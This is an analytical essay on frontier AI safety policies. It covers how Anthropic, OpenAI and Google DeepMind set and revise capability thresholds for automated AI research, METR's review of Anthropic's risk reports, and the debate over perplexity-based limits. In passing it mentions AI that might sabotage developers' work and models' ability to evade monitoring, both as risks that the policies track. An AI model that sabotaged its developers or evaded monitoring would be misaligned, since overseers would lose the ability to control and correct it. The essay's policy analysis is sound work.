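Safety policies avoid some of these problems by setting thresholds for particular abilities. Each threshold is a capability level at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. But companies can change these thresholds too. Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times and records most of the changes in a public log (Anthropic, 2026).

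| Version | Date | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | An autonomy test using "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" |
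| 3.4 | July 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", or AI able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers |

Anthropic's 2023 policy tested whether a model could work alone, not whether it could do research. Anthropic used the test's tasks as placeholders and later admitted replacing them without updating the policy, although it thought the new tests were better. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, included thresholds for AI research, and version 2.1 split them into two levels so that each could have its own safeguards.

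On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower, entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. By July, the policy had no entry-level threshold for research.

That timing looks bad, because a company trying to avoid its own rules would remove a threshold just as models approached it. But some of the precautions attached to the old threshold remain. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. The rewritten policy also has a separate threshold for AI that companies rely on heavily and that might sabotage their work. An AI could cross that threshold without being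 a good researcher.

Readers had pointed out that "double" in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could refer either to the rate of AI progress or to researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a 9-fold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

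Suppose AI makes researchers so productive that their methods improve 9-fold in a year instead of the usual 3-fold, while computing power still grows 3-fold. The total improvement is then 27-fold instead of 9-fold, which is only 1.5 times the normal rate because improvements multiply (9^1.5 = 27). So doubling the rate at which methods improve wouldn't be enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy, which is true if it had always meant progress, but the threshold became much harder to meet for anyone who had read version 3.0 the other way.

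The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, but Version 3.4 doesn't specify any years. It requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest such progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models. If normal progress is 9-fold a year but the fastest was 12-fold, doubling the pace requires a 144-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. The newer baseline may isolate AI's contribution better, but someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

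### What happens after a threshold

Anthropic also changed what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed the relevant threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Many of the policy's goals are public targets rather than "hard commitments".

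Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. But every company can make this argument at once. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

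The change in what the threshold triggers matters to forecasters as much as the change in its wording. Someone who estimated in 2025 that Anthropic would meet its threshold in 2026 may have expected strict safeguards to follow automatically. That expectation could be wrong even if the estimated date is right.

### METR's investigation

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

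METR staff then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October 2026 to investigate the speed-up. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Most of the public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster comes from the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines a model's benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement increased 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR was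 confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The public can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

These figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and its confidence interval extends well above and below 2. A different baseline could also change the answer. If AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025, and progress without it would have been 10% slower, the speedup is about 2.1 times (1.9 ÷ 0.9). If the fastest earlier period without AI's help was 10% faster than METR's baseline, the speedup is about 1.7 times (1.9 ÷ 1.1).

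### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic was more definite in public than in private about AI's effect on the pace of its research. In a risk report published in August, it said that AI was speeding up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

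METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give early warning. Treating a crossing as evidence that catastrophe is likely would repeat the mistake of the forecaster who mixed two definitions of AGI.

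While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic filed another amendment, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), saying it had decided that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was advancing in general, not on what its current models had done. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

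Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", also meant that Anthropic didn't have to wait for proof. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

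Counting expectations toward a threshold is useful because safeguards that arrive after a dangerous capability may be too late. But it makes the threshold depend on a forecast, which a company can change in either direction without releasing or testing anything. An outside evaluator could recalculate a benchmark score, but would find it harder to show that Anthropic should have expected to meet the threshold in August instead of November.

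### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses a different threshold for much the same danger. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, AI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it either acts as a superhuman research scientist or lets developers produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that doubled its rate of progress could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

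The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Its reasoning, much like Anthropic's, is that one company's restraint does less good when others ignore the danger. A similar objection applies, that the least careful company could end up weakening everyone's safeguards.

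The companies have also disagreed about which dangers need thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, choosing to address it through usage rules and instructions to models. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, citing its research on how AI manipulates people. Counting the thresholds crossed at each company therefore wouldn't measure how much more dangerous AI had become, because an equally persuasive model might cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

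### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI worried that developers might otherwise race each other without leaving enough time for safety. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

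The trigger in OpenAI's charter for helping a rival is an AGI timeline, so it depends on the definition of AGI. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI, which it described as working through a computer, would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI had accepted that forecast and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, it might have had to start helping Anthropic. But it could have replied that the charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which might take much longer.

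*Their principles*, a commentary on the principles that Altman published in 2026, notes that they omit the promise and calls it "gone". OpenAI instead promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. The commentator objects that this prepares readers for OpenAI to abandon whichever principle becomes inconvenient. Leaving a promise out of a later document doesn't formally cancel it, but a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

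If Brockman's September announcement was right and OpenAI has already reached AGI, the promise is irrelevant anyway, because no other project can get there first. But the condition could still apply if Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition. OpenAI's own view of whether it had reached AGI would then help determine whether it had to assist a competitor, much as in its old contract with Microsoft.

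### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, without reference to human work. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

Perplexity comes from the probabilities a model gives to the next word fragment. If it always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's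 models began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

Altman and Brockman supported the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that companies need shared rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

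Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss therefore doesn't capture what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as solving problems and writing code by rewarding good results.

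oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of Kaplan's examples. AECI is the same index that METR used.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. A loss limit would also barely distinguish between Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss even though their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

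Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Each company also tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI can't be compared with a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic, although the trends can be compared.

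These are serious objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan also wants several measures, covering models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear from the argument about perplexity. A more important difference may be that Kaplan's proposal would place outside evaluators inside companies, while The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in OpenAI's essays.

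### Can a measure be both stable and relevant?

Loss is an attractive measure because a company could use it for years, testing every new model on the same hidden text and comparing the results. But this works only if the text stays the same. If OpenAI replaced its test code with newer code, much of it written by AI, the new code might be easier for a model to predict, and the loss would fall even if the model were no better.

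A limit on computing power would be easier to check, and Anthropic already proposes publishing how it allocates computing power. But a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, the same computing power achieves 9 times as much after two years.

Measures more closely tied to the danger tend to change faster. Benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, so an index such as AECI needs new tests to remain useful. Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

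Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. Sarma and colleagues suggest a share above 50% as one possible reason to reconsider long timelines. This measure is much more relevant than perplexity to the danger of runaway progress, but it has the same weakness as measuring the share of all work that AI can do. If AI runs a million experiments that no person would have bothered to run, its share of research could pass 50% while people still make every important decision.

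Using a measure as a limit can also make it less relevant, because it gives companies a reason to improve their models in ways the measure misses. A single measure is therefore unlikely to stay both stable and relevant for long. Companies could instead use several measures and replace them one at a time, reporting results on both the old and new measures at each change, as METR did for its time horizons.

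The same approach would make a rewritten threshold easier to judge. A company could publish an assessment of its latest model under both the old wording and the new. Anthropic came close to doing this in February 2026, when it assessed Opus 4.6 under the entry-level research threshold two weeks before publishing the rewrite. Assessing Mythos 5.2 under the old threshold too would show whether the new wording made a difference.
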